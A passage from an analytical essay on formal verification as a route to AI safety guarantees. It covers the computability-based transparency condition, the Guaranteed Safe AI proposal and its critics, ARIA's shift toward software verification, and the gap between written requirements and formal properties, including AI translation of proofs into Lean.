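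The condition is that running an algorithm on a machine must not alter the function it is supposed to compute. On a digital computer, the result may depend on a real number but not on which sequence of approximations to that number the algorithm receives. In the two-unknown problem, an algorithm breaks this rule if it reads the coefficients to ten binary places and uses the variable whose coefficient looks larger. When both coefficients are exactly 1, its choice of variable depends on a tiny reading error that is not part of the problem.

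Boche and colleagues prove that a function has a transparent digital implementation if and only if it is Borel–Turing computable. Together with their earlier theorems, this means that no transparent digital algorithm solves basis pursuit or the square-root lasso for all inputs. They look to analog hardware because a BSS machine can transparently implement every function it can compute, including basis pursuit with real inputs. They again acknowledge that such a machine may be impossible to build.

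The condition matches the legal idea poorly. A finished ReLU network is computable, as Boche and colleagues also note, so even one with a hundred billion weights meets the condition, although nobody may be able to explain its decisions. This is consistent with their description of the condition as a minimum requirement. The bigger problem is that some simple rules don't meet it. "Approve the loan if the income is at least 30,000" is easy to explain, but it is not computable for real-valued incomes because the decision jumps at 30,000. (With incomes in whole cents, the difficulty disappears.) A lack of computability is therefore weak evidence that the people affected can't understand a decision.

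Boche and colleagues also concede that society might accept systems without this property. Self-driving cars, for example, could become common because they reduce accidents, although liability questions might prevent this.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees that cover a system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Such a guarantee requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in the model. The vancomycin controller has this structure on a small scale, with a model of the body, a limit on the drug concentration and programs that check the proof.

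The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can write good enough models and specifications. Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI", argues that the proofs will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that the software would run correctly but not that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the biological modelling some proposals need would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

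Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be inexact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a virus could be proved harmless by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. A test this cautious would also reject some useful gene therapies.

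The reply shows that exact simulation is unnecessary, but using a cautious model still requires evidence that it leaves out nothing dangerous. The specification can also be too narrow. A DNA sequence that can't produce a human virus might still code for a toxin or a crop disease. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. The post concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

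Part of the disagreement comes from a misunderstanding. Dickson says the proponents promise zero failures, but Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The commenter who used the word "risible" also objected that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This objection fails because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it is wrong.

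Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, which makes the verifier's work easier, but no proof can show that a model of a human body is right.

The largest recent change in this line of work has been a move towards software. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme on such guarantees, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had cancelled the selection for the programme's planned machine-learning track. It instead widened its mathematical toolkit, originally meant for controlling physical systems, to areas such as software and hardware verification. It did so because, according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. ARIA expects to start with cybersecurity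 and microelectronics. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) call for mathematical verification to become a national mission.

Software suits this approach because its specification can be exact, such as that a circuit multiplies any two 64-bit numbers correctly. The proof is also about the program an AI system wrote, so nobody has to certify the AI system itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software too, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

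### From a requirement in words to a formal property

Every proof needs a formal statement, and somebody has to decide whether it matches the requirement in words. Suppose a car's camera must recognise stop signs despite small changes to the image. A common formal version is that the network keeps its answer when no colour value changes by more than 8/255. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel looks harmless, but it can change the values along the sign's edges by much more, so the proof doesn't cover it, or a sticker on the sign. The formal property can also be too strict. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, some images changed within this limit no longer showed the original object, and for those images the property requires a wrong answer.

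Translation is difficult even in mathematics, where texts are far more precise than laws. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines how AI systems translate written proofs into Lean. In one test, the theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, which established the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

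Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. A lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. They say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but doesn't verify every step of the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

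For a safety proof, that kind of mismatch is mostly harmless. A regulator can accept a machine-checked proof that takes a different route from the company's written explanation, as long as it proves the right property. It is much more serious if the proof and the explanation state different properties, and Lean can't detect this because it accepts a correct proof of any statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts has an infinite Solvability Complexity Index, which would make it harder than the halting problem. But their argument concerns a procedure that must work for every text. A regulator only needs to interpret one requirement at a time and can ask whoever wrote it what it means.

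People can also test a specification before relying on it. "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests using AI tools to find surprising consequences of a draft, such as allowing the network to misread a stop sign after a one-pixel shift. According to Li and colleagues, people or institutions must keep the authority to set or revise a system's goal, even when machines do the routine checking. In the vancomycin example, the software can prove that the concentration stays below the limit, but a doctor has to decide whether that limit is safe for the patient.
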